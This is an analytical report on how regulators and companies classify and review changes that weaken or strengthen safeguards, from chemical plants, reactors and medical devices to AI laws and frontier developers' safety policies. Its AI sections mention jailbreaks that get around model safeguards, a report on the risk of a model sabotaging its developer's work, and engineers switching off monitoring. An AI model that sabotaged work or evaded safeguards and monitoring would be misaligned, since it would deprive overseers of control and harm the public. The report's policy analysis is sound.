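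A direction test might not have caught this change. The company hadn't removed an alarm or a relief valve, and a pipe across a gap may have looked like ordinary plumbing. Somebody would have had to analyze the pipe to learn that it made the plant less safe. A rule that requires analysis only for loosening changes doesn't help when people need that analysis to tell whether a change is loosening.

Some dangerous changes don't involve new equipment. CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, describes a 1998 power failure at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington. While the power and steam were off, tarry oil cooled and began to solidify in a pipe, and the operators couldn't inject steam by the normal route. Their usual procedure didn't fit the situation, and a fire in the unit killed six people. OSHA's guidelines say operating outside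 the established limits requires review and approval, but people are least likely to stop for a review when something has already gone wrong.

### How often poor management of change contributes to accidents

The figures vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. Piong and colleagues started with more than 1,000 accidents between 1990 and 2015, from databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, and analyzed 630 that involved failures of safety management. They identified 1,633 causes, of which management of change accounted for 149, or 9.1 percent. This is a share of causes, although they sometimes describe it as a share of accidents. Because most accidents had more than one cause, the share of accidents could be as high as 24 percent.

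*Process Safety Incidents* (Baybutt, 2016) examined 68 completed CSB investigations and found problems with process changes in 34 percent of them. Among the 28 investigations at plants covered by OSHA's rule, the share was 39 percent. This doesn't show that the rule fails, because the share represents only 11 accidents and the rule covers plants with especially dangerous processes. The accidents also involved five issues each on average, so better management of change might not have prevented all 11.

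Other studies have found management of change less important. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents at US chemical manufacturers, and management of change wasn't among the nine most significant factors. Design and preventive maintenance came first. But paragraph (l) was one of the five parts of the rule that OSHA cited these manufacturers for most often. Many companies apparently break it without having a serious accident, or at least not one that investigators blame on the change.

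*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 incidents from 2020 to 2025. Failure to keep equipment in sound condition was the main cause of 22, and human or organizational factors were the main cause of 19. Management of change wasn't among the most frequent factors. However, the CSB had only summarized these incidents, not fully investigated them, and a short summary may not reveal that a company reviewed a change badly years earlier.

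At the other extreme, Piong and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 percent of large accidents trace to management of change. Nearly every accident has some change in its history, so a broad enough definition could produce a figure that high.

None of these studies separates changes that reduce safety from changes that improve it, so they can't show whether reviewing safety improvements is worthwhile. Piong and colleagues come closest by sorting their 149 cases into types. About 46 percent were changes that somebody had requested, for example to raise production. This group includes improvements to safety systems, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Another 31 percent followed a breakdown, when people were hurrying to restart production and often simplified the risk assessment. Temporary changes made up 10 percent.

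### Stricter treatment for switching off a safety device

Chemical plants often treat bypasses more strictly than other changes that loosen safeguards. A bypass temporarily disables a safety device, for example so that a technician can test an interlock without shutting the plant down. Company procedures commonly limit how long a bypass can last and require a more senior person to approve a longer or riskier one. A shift supervisor might be able to approve a bypass until the end of the shift, while a longer one would need the plant manager's signature and somebody to watch the reading that the interlock normally checks.

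Paragraph (l) doesn't require this difference in treatment, but OSHA's guidelines partly support it. In them, OSHA says that changes to alarms and interlocks need review. It also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. Because such changes tend to become permanent, it recommends that companies set and monitor a time limit for each one, then check that the equipment is back in its original condition. This advice applies to temporary changes that increase or reduce safety, but it matters most for bypasses, because forgetting to remove an extra alarm is rarely as dangerous as forgetting to turn one back on.

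A time limit also helps when a manager wrongly approves a bypass. If the approval expires after a day, somebody has to ask again and explain why the plant still needs the bypass.

These precautions depend on people noticing that they are disabling a safeguard. The Loss Prevention Bulletin describes an accident at a French chemical plant, in a tank with an agitator (a mixer) that the process didn't need. The company had moved the tank from another unit 16 years earlier without reviewing the change. In 2006 the plant locked the agitator to keep it from starting, but workers later removed the lock during poorly controlled maintenance. In 2013 the agitator started by accident, and friction heated the contents until they began to decompose. The smell reached Paris and the south of England, and tens of thousands of people reported feeling ill. The maintenance workers may not have thought of removing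 the lock as a change to the plant.

Changes meant to improve safety can also lead to bypasses. In some of the French bureau's cases, companies installed unsuitable sensors, which gave so many false alarms that operators permanently bypassed them. Reviewing the sensors before installation might have prevented the bypasses.

### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's requirements for management of change have stayed the same since 1992, and the eCFR still listed the original five matters in August 2026. The agency announced in 2022 that it was considering changes to the wider rule on chemical process safety, but it had not proposed any by February 2024, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists.

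EPA has a parallel program to protect people who live near chemical plants, and its management of change requirement is much like OSHA's. In February 2026, EPA proposed to remove or weaken many of the requirements it had added in 2024, and estimated that this would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) doesn't list management of change among the subjects it would alter. The plan was still a proposal on August 7, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

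The proposal could still affect how well companies manage changes, because it would cut back audits by outside firms. Companies review their own changes, so an outside auditor is one of the few people who might notice that a plant has been calling too many changes replacements in kind. EPA expects the cutback in audits to save companies between $1.9 million and $7.5 million a year.

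## How changes end up in the wrong class

The company that wants to make a change usually decides which class it belongs in. This is sensible because the company knows its own plant or product best, but the company also avoids a delay if it decides that no approval is needed. For a reactor, approval can mean a license amendment, which KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, reports can take months or years of hearings and appeals. Companies can also misclassify a change in good faith, for example because of an undetected error in their analysis.

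### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in both reactors at its San Onofre plant in January 2010 and January 2011. The overhaul cost $670 million, according to KPBS. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them, so the tubes are part of the barrier that keeps radioactive material in.

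Edison evaluated the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that it needed license amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for repairing tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for the first reactor in 2009 and found nothing wrong with it.

On January 31, 2012, one of the newer generators began to leak, and Edison shut that reactor down. Edison estimated that the leak exposed a member of the public to only 0.00005 millirem, a two-millionth of the yearly limit (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). But more than 100 tubes had worn against each other after about a year of use. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers expected, and the tubes vibrated. In June 2013, Edison announced that it would close both reactors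 permanently.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, looked into the case in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The inspector general asked NRC officials whether Edison had needed an amendment for the new generators, and whether the NRC could have found the problem by reviewing one. The report didn't settle the first question. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes its conclusion that there was "no assurance" that the NRC's 2009 inspection had reached the right answer.

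A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inquiry that Edison should have applied for prior approval, and that the NRC wouldn't have approved the design (World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*). This was one official's opinion, given after the design had failed.

The inquiry did find gaps in Edison's paperwork. Edison's screening didn't mention that at least 14 methods of analysis listed in the safety report had changed with the new generators, so Edison never explained whether any of these changes needed approval under criterion (viii). Edison had also switched from one computer program to another and treated this as a revision of the same method, so its evaluation didn't say whether the NRC had approved the new program for that use. NRC inspectors called this a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would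 ever have needed approval.

Dapas and colleagues, who were senior NRC managers, reached a firmer conclusion five months after the inquiry. They wrote that the inspections after the leak had found Edison's decision consistent with the rule. Their view wasn't independent, because Dapas ran the regional office that had carried out the 2009 inspection, but their main argument is good. Engineers apply the eight criteria to what they believe about the new equipment, and separate quality rules require the owner to verify the design first. Edison believed the tubes would hold, so it may have classified the change correctly even though the generators later failed.

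An amendment review might have caught the error if the NRC's reviewers had checked the vibration calculations themselves, but nobody can test this now.

Some people suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid an NRC review. Dapas and colleagues saw no safety or compliance problem with an owner doing this, and NEI's guide lists redesign as an option when a change would otherwise need approval. If the criteria are good, allowing this pushes owners toward designs that preserve safety. But it also makes gaps in the criteria matter more, because engineers who design a change to meet the criteria have less reason to worry about anything the criteria leave out.

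The NRC's own decisions raised a similar classification question. According to the NRC, the environmental group Friends of the Earth argued in June 2012 that Edison had broken the rule. The group also argued that the NRC's process for deciding whether the plant could restart was really a license amendment, which would have given the public a right to ask for a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013, but the commissioners vacated its decision after Edison closed the plant.

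### Refueling at Millstone

Change control normally begins when somebody proposes a change. At Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, the plant's routine had departed from its safety report, but nobody treated this as a change that needed a decision. The plant regularly moved all of its fuel into a storage pool during refueling, although its analysis of the pool's cooling treated this as unusual. Used fuel gives off heat, so moving all of it puts more strain on the cooling system.

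The practice didn't cause an accident, but it led the NRC to question how the whole rule was working. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, describes the review that followed. In that review, the NRC staff decided that an owner who finds a mismatch between the plant and its safety report doesn't need to evaluate it as a change if the owner fixes it promptly. An owner who passes up the first reasonable opportunity to fix it has in effect made a change and has to apply the rule.

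If the mismatch turned out to need NRC approval, a running plant could normally continue operating as long as the necessary equipment still worked and the owner applied for an amendment within days. If the plant shut down, it couldn't restart until the owner had corrected the mismatch or the NRC had approved it. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, kept the principle that owners must review a mismatch they don't correct, even one that has existed since the plant got its license.

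The review also found problems with the baseline. The NRC hadn't made sure that owners added all new analyses to their safety reports, so a plant might contain modifications that its report didn't describe, and later changes to those parts could escape the rule. The staff also objected to owners deleting material from their reports merely because they considered it unimportant.

Thompson wrote that the NRC staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that owners evaluated, and that evaluations had improved since the industry published its 1989 guide. This is somewhat reassuring, but owners evaluate only the changes they notice, so a count of faulty evaluations would not have included Millstone's refueling. Finding that kind of problem requires comparing the plant with its documents, whether or not the owner has proposed a change. A companion paper, NRC (1997), discusses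 special design inspections and a plan of more than 100 actions to deal with licensing problems at Millstone and two other plants.

### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through a patient's mouth into the top of the small intestine, for example to clear a blocked bile duct. Hospitals clean and reuse it. On the TJF-Q180V, Olympus sealed a narrow channel that was open on some earlier models. The designers presumably wanted to keep fluid out of a space that is hard to clean, so the change may have looked like an improvement.

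Devices like this usually reach the US market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A company that modifies a cleared device has to file again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This test depends mainly on the size of the effect, so a large improvement can need clearance too. The company applies the test itself, and if it decides not to file, it must keep a document explaining why in case FDA asks to see it (The Rheumatologist).

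Olympus put the TJF-Q180V duodenoscope on the market without a new clearance. According to Newmarker, an editor at a medical device magazine, FDA disclosed this in early 2015, after news of outbreaks of drug-resistant infections in hospitals. *Senate Investigation Blames Superbug Outbreaks on Poor FDA Oversight* (Mezher, 2016) describes a later US Senate report that linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 outbreaks, which infected about 250 patients in the United States and Europe between 2012 and 2015. These figures aren't limited to Olympus's model.

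An earlier review might have prevented some of the infections. When FDA reviewed an application for the device, Olympus issued new, validated cleaning instructions, which it could have written and validated before selling the device. In January 2016 the company also recalled the duodenoscope to change its design. FDA cleared the new design, which was meant to reduce the risk of infection (Citeline's *FDA Clears Redesigned Olympus Duodenoscope As Olympus Readies To Replace Old Scopes*). Dworetzky (2016) cites newspaper reports that Olympus had known of possible design problems since mid-2012 without telling the US government or US hospitals.

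It is hard to say how many infections a review would have prevented. The FDA let Olympus keep selling the old version while it reviewed the application. The FDA has since concluded that newer duodenoscopes can carry a lower risk of infection than older ones with fixed end caps, so the sealed channel probably wasn't the only part that affected that risk.

FDA found that Fujifilm, like Olympus, should have filed for clearance of a modified duodenoscope, and it examined Pentax's reasons for not filing for one of its own. These three companies supplied the whole US market. Since at least two of them misjudged whether to file, the rule itself may be part of the problem, rather than carelessness alone. The Senate report recommended stronger guidance on when modified devices need clearance, according to Relias Media's *New duodenoscope recalls and revised reprocessing instructions*.

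### The zirconium plates at Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Six conical parts below the core guided the flow of sodium. The builders lined these parts with thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point, to protect them from molten fuel in a severe accident. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates this addition to 1959.

On October 5, 1966, the reactor was running at about 30 percent power when radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut it down. Zirconium from the plates had come loose, and the flowing sodium had carried it up against the bottom of the core. It blocked 97 percent of the flow to two fuel assemblies, and both partly melted. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, says that workers later removed the conical parts the plates had been protecting,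 after deciding that those parts had no useful safety function.

There were warnings in June and August 1966, when sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies at temperatures up to nearly 50 percent higher than others, according to UCS's *Meltdown Proof*. Workers rearranged the assemblies to see whether that would help, but didn't find the cause until after the accident.

The plates predate 10 CFR 50.59, which was adopted in 1962, but they show how a direction test could go wrong. An engineer who looked only at their purpose would call them a tightening change and might screen them out of full evaluation. If the engineer also considered a plate coming off, they would see that it could block the coolant and would send the change for full evaluation. Under the NRC's 2001 guide for inspectors, a full evaluation should explore what would happen if a part failed, but this helps only if the engineer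 thinks of the right failure.

### What regulators check afterwards

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives NRC staff estimates that plant owners screen about 475 changes per reactor each year and fully evaluate about five of them against the eight criteria. The staff also estimate that owners apply for a license amendment because of those criteria alone about once per site every ten years. In that time, a plant with one reactor screens nearly 5,000 changes. Most of the decisions that could go wrong are therefore made during screening, and owners' reports to the NRC don't cover the changes they screen out.

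Inspectors can look at those changes, but they see only a few. Under an earlier procedure, the NRC told them to consider reviewing 12 to 25 screenings or similar decisions per inspection, along with 6 to 12 full evaluations. Twenty-five screenings would be about 5 percent of the screenings done at one reactor in a year.

Inspectors will probably review fewer decisions under 10 CFR 50.59 now. Since July 2026, they have followed the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), which calls for an inspection of 175 to 210 hours at each plant every three years. These decisions are one of many subjects inspectors can choose, and the NRC allows about five hours to review each decision. The procedure's five sample plans include at most one such decision each, and two include none. Even if inspectors spent all 210 hours on these decisions, they could review only 42, which is less than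 2 percent of the roughly 2,850 changes a plant with two reactors would have screened in those three years.

Inspectors can ask for a list of every screening from the past four years and choose the riskiest-looking ones. But a list of titles may not help much if a misclassified change has a title that makes it sound routine.

Before July, the NRC did this kind of inspection every year. Obadina and Siwy calculate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the new schedule cuts the effort from 175 hours a year to about 58. The cut is part of a wider reduction in routine inspection hours, which the NRC estimates at 38 percent.

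*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the NRC staff's reasons for inspecting less. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led toward a serious accident fell by about 60 percent. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as common since 2020 as in the program's first five years. These are good reasons to think that plants have become safer overall, but they are weaker evidence that owners sort changes correctly, because a change can use up safety margin for years without causing an event. King also proposed keeping at least two inspectors permanently at each site, who may notice some problems that visiting teams miss.

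Periodic reports are a weaker check than they seem, because the regulator may not review them. The NRC planned to stop reviewing owners' summaries of their full evaluations as of October 2016, although owners still have to send them. Managers said inspections would provide enough oversight, but that is harder to argue now that there are fewer inspections. Even before then, the NRC hadn't always kept up with reports. World Nuclear News says San Onofre submitted six updates to its safety report over ten years, and the NRC documented reviews of only two.

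Checking is also difficult for inspectors. They told the 2016 auditors that NEI's guide was hard to use, and one with more than ten years of experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to learn what "more than a minimal increase" meant. The NRC branch in charge of the rule thought it was the best guide written on the subject. But an inspector who finds the test hard to apply will probably also struggle to show that an owner has misapplied it.

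The NRC can penalize an owner who should have asked for approval and didn't. But staff told the auditors that they lacked clear guidance on when a violation was more than minor and how severe it was. If a mistake will probably be treated as a minor violation, fear of a penalty won't do much to offset the advantage of avoiding a long review.

A regulator can also order a company to reverse a change, but this becomes harder once people depend on the change. FDA could have treated the TJF-Q180V as a device that Olympus had no permission to sell, but it let sales continue, perhaps because hospitals needed the device. The NRC staff adopted a similar compromise after Millstone. They usually let a running plant continue but could stop a plant that had shut down from restarting.

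### How often companies get the class wrong

No regulator seems to have published an error rate for these decisions. The 2016 audit counted the screenings but didn't estimate how many were wrong. It mentioned that one NRC branch had studied the process, but the study was still an unpublished draft, and the branch in charge of the rule hadn't received it. Thompson gives no number for the "small subset", and the 14 methods missing from San Onofre's screening all come from one project.

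Inspection results can't easily fill this gap. If an inspector picked 25 screenings at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 percent (at 95 percent confidence). For a reactor with 475 screenings a year, that would be more than 50 mistakes. If engineers wrongly screened out one important change that year, a random sample of 25 would have about a 5 percent chance of including it. In practice, inspectors look for the changes that matter most for safety instead of choosing at random. This makes them more likely to find a serious mistake, but it means their results don't give an error rate for all changes.

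Accidents can't give an error rate either, because correct classifications don't produce accidents. The audit describes one correct classification, in which an owner screened a plan to install a flood outlet device and decided that it didn't need a full evaluation. NRC inspectors later checked the records and agreed. There may be thousands of similar cases for every San Onofre, or many mistakes that haven't yet done visible harm.

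The NRC could find out how often changes are misclassified with fairly little work. It could draw about 300 screenings at random from across the industry and have people outside the companies classify the changes again. If they found no mistakes, the NRC could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent. At five hours per screening, this would take about 1,500 hours. That is at least seven times the new inspection budget for a single plant, but only about three screenings, or 15 hours, per reactor.

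## What AI laws and developers' policies require when safeguards change

The main AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union don't require a developer to get a regulator's approval before weakening a safeguard on a general-purpose AI model. They rely mostly on publication and notices to officials, which can come after the change takes effect. Some developers' safety policies treat loosening and tightening safeguards differently, but those policies let the company approve its own changes.

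### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers of frontier models, which are roughly the models that take the most computing power to train. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

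Developers can make a change first and report it afterward, whether it increases or reduces safety. A developer that stopped testing whether its models could help make biological weapons would have the same reporting deadline as one that started testing twice as often. The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to decide whether a change counts.

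The duty to comply makes the law slightly directional in practice. A developer that does more than it promised in its framework still complies, but one that does less breaks the law unless it amends the framework. How much this matters depends on how specific the framework is. A developer that promises a filter that blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests in a particular test can't switch to one that blocks 80 percent without amending the framework, but it probably can if it promised only "appropriate filters". The nuclear rule has a similar gap because it doesn't protect what a plant's safety report leaves out, but the NRC at least reviews that report when it licenses the plant.

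California also requires a transparency report before or when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer writes and applies its own test for whether a modification is substantial, and has to explain that test in its framework. Switching off a filter that runs separately from the model might not count as modifying the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments for models that developers use internally, normally every three months.

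Anthropic supported the law, writing in a blog post that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That is a fair description, since a developer can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly.

New York's law has the same 30-day clause but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its safety practices or doesn't follow its own framework.

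Developers must also register with a new state office and renew the registration when its information changes materially, but that information covers owners and contact details, not safeguards. The office has opened registration, and the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on November 17 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

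Illinois also copies the 30-day clause and adds the first mandatory independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might notice that a developer had weakened a safeguard without amending its framework, but only after the change was made. The framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

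AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with AI. This is a good reason not to write a list of required safeguards into law, but a weaker one for not reviewing changes that loosen safeguards, because a reviewer could compare a developer's new safeguards with its old ones without prescribing either. However, the state would need people who could make that comparison quickly, and a slow review could keep a useless safeguard in place for months.

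### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a direction test. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the act against general-purpose AI developers, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

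The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* commits signatories to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, and to notifying the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. A signatory that updates its framework must record how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. This deadline is shorter than California's 30 days, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. The same rules apply whether the update increases or reduces safety.

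The code's rules for individual models depend more on whether a change reduces safety. A signatory writes a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish a new risk assessment before making the changed model available.

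Suppose the explanation relies on training the model to refuse questions about making nerve agents. If the developer wanted to relax that training, it would probably have to redo the assessment first. Making the refusals more reliable wouldn't require a new assessment, because it wouldn't undermine the explanation. But the developer decides both whether the explanation still holds and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the procedure is more like a reactor owner's own evaluation than a license amendment.

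The code also has a rule for whole models that depends on whether safety has decreased. Developers must normally use outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of the relevant capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk.

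The AI Act's term "substantial modification" comes from a different part of the law, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change, made once a system is on the market, that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment, which it can often carry out itself. A change of purpose counts even if the new use is safer. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

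Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test could miss some dangerous changes that loosen safeguards, because a short round of extra training that takes little computing power can remove most of a model's refusals.

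### Developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats loosening safeguards differently from tightening them in several places. In version 3.4, effective July 8, the company promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It may, for example, replace one filter with another, but the new filter is supposed to be at least as good. Anthropic decides whether it is, and reports updates in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

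The promise about other safeguards is less strict. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The policy therefore discourages changes that weaken safeguards but lets the company make them before reporting them.

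The "strong attempt" applies only to lasting changes. Temporary changes can be dangerous too, which is why chemical plants often limit how long a bypass can last. Engineers at an AI company might turn off a monitoring system for a week because it was slowing down an important project, and people outside the company might not hear about it until months after the engineers turned it back on.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals and says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Readers can partly check this because the company keeps the old wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. The page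 lists the goal as completed on October 6.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the policy itself. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is sooner than California law requires. The procedure is the same whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. It is a form of prior approval, and the board is less involved in day-to-day work than the people proposing the change, but it is still responsible for the company's success.

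A new version of a policy can loosen some safeguards and tighten others. In July, Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose when it redacts something from a public Risk Report, as its previous report had already done. It also stopped promising the unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 people. It said some information is sensitive enough to restrict further, especially as the company grows. The nuclear rule would require evaluating these changes separately, so the new disclosure requirement couldn't make up for promising the unredacted report to fewer people.

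The same update contained something close to a method change. Anthropic recommends much stronger precautions across the industry once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and it revised its definition of that threshold. Under the new definition, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress is steady or slowing. The company reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and that something else might keep offsetting the tools' effect. This reading is plausible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach even though no model has changed. A reactor owner that changed its analysis in a similar way would probably need the NRC's approval, whereas Anthropic needed only its board's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, did list the new threshold among the changes since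 the previous report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

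Those conditions apply only when OpenAI loosens its safeguards. Requiring it to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer does little if that developer has almost none, so most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a committee of the board. The same people judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, so they could also decide that an earlier classification was too high.

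The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on the decision to release a model. It defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before the company makes a model at one of these levels generally available, a corporate governance body must decide that the company's safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) is adequate. Google reviews the framework at least once a year and can then tighten or loosen both the levels and the safeguards.

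Competition can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's policy commits the company to "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a release to do so.

### Safeguards that Anthropic has relaxed or raised

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic relaxed its security standard for protecting its more dangerous models from theft, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. The standard already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic (2026) called the change a minor revision.

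The policy's changelog gives the reasons. The biological and chemical weapons scenarios behind the standard involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing a model. Anthropic based this argument on how an attack would probably happen and gave no test results. A reviewer might have asked how the company knew what its employees could do.

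On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard, with stronger protections against misuse. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. EU bank regulation also applies the stricter requirements to changes when there is doubt.

Anthropic took another similar precaution in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, though its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the threshold.

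Two weeks later, the company made a much larger loosening change. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

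The policy argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore loosened its commitment based on a forecast of how competitors would behave, rather than on evidence that the old commitment was unnecessary for safety. The forecast may be right, but a company that wants to keep releasing models has an obvious reason to believe it.

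Anthropic (2026) presented the new version partly as a way to increase transparency and accountability, and that version did introduce the Risk Reports and published goals. Under a rule that required approval for changes that loosen safeguards, a reviewer could have accepted those additions at once and considered the end of the pause commitment separately.

It isn't clear that SB 53 would have covered this change if Anthropic hadn't announced it. Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. If a promise appeared only in the scaling policy, Anthropic could presumably remove it without changing the framework.

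In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was narrower than the company's old commitment, which also covered development. No policy required it, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission. Its policy specifically allows it to pause when it thinks this is appropriate.

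Ending the pause would be a loosening change. A drug maker that adds a warning on its own usually needs FDA's approval to remove it, but no US regulator has to approve the end of a voluntary pause. Ending it might not require a board vote either, since the pause isn't part of the written policy, though the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant releases. Anthropic's chief executive, who announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), writes there that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. At present, whether developers hold a model back depends mostly on their willingness.

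### Plans approved in advance for medical AI

When the maker of an AI medical device applies to sell it, FDA lets the maker get future changes approved too by submitting a predetermined change control plan. This is a form of process approval, like the NRC's proposal for calculation methods. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. Without a plan, the maker has to file a new application for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for software that needs frequent retraining.

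In the plan, the maker lists the specific changes it expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release each update. If FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and each new version passes the tests.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. It catches 94 percent of strokes and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy scans. The plan lets the maker retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided that the new version catches at least 94 percent and wrongly flags no more than 10 percent:

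| New version | Strokes it catches | Healthy scans it wrongly flags | Can the maker release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 9% | Yes |
| B | 92% | 6% | No |
| C | 97% | 13% | No |

Doctors could disagree about whether version C is safer than the original, because it catches more strokes but produces more false alarms. Under the plan, nobody has to settle this at the time of the change. The maker can drop version C or ask the FDA to review it.

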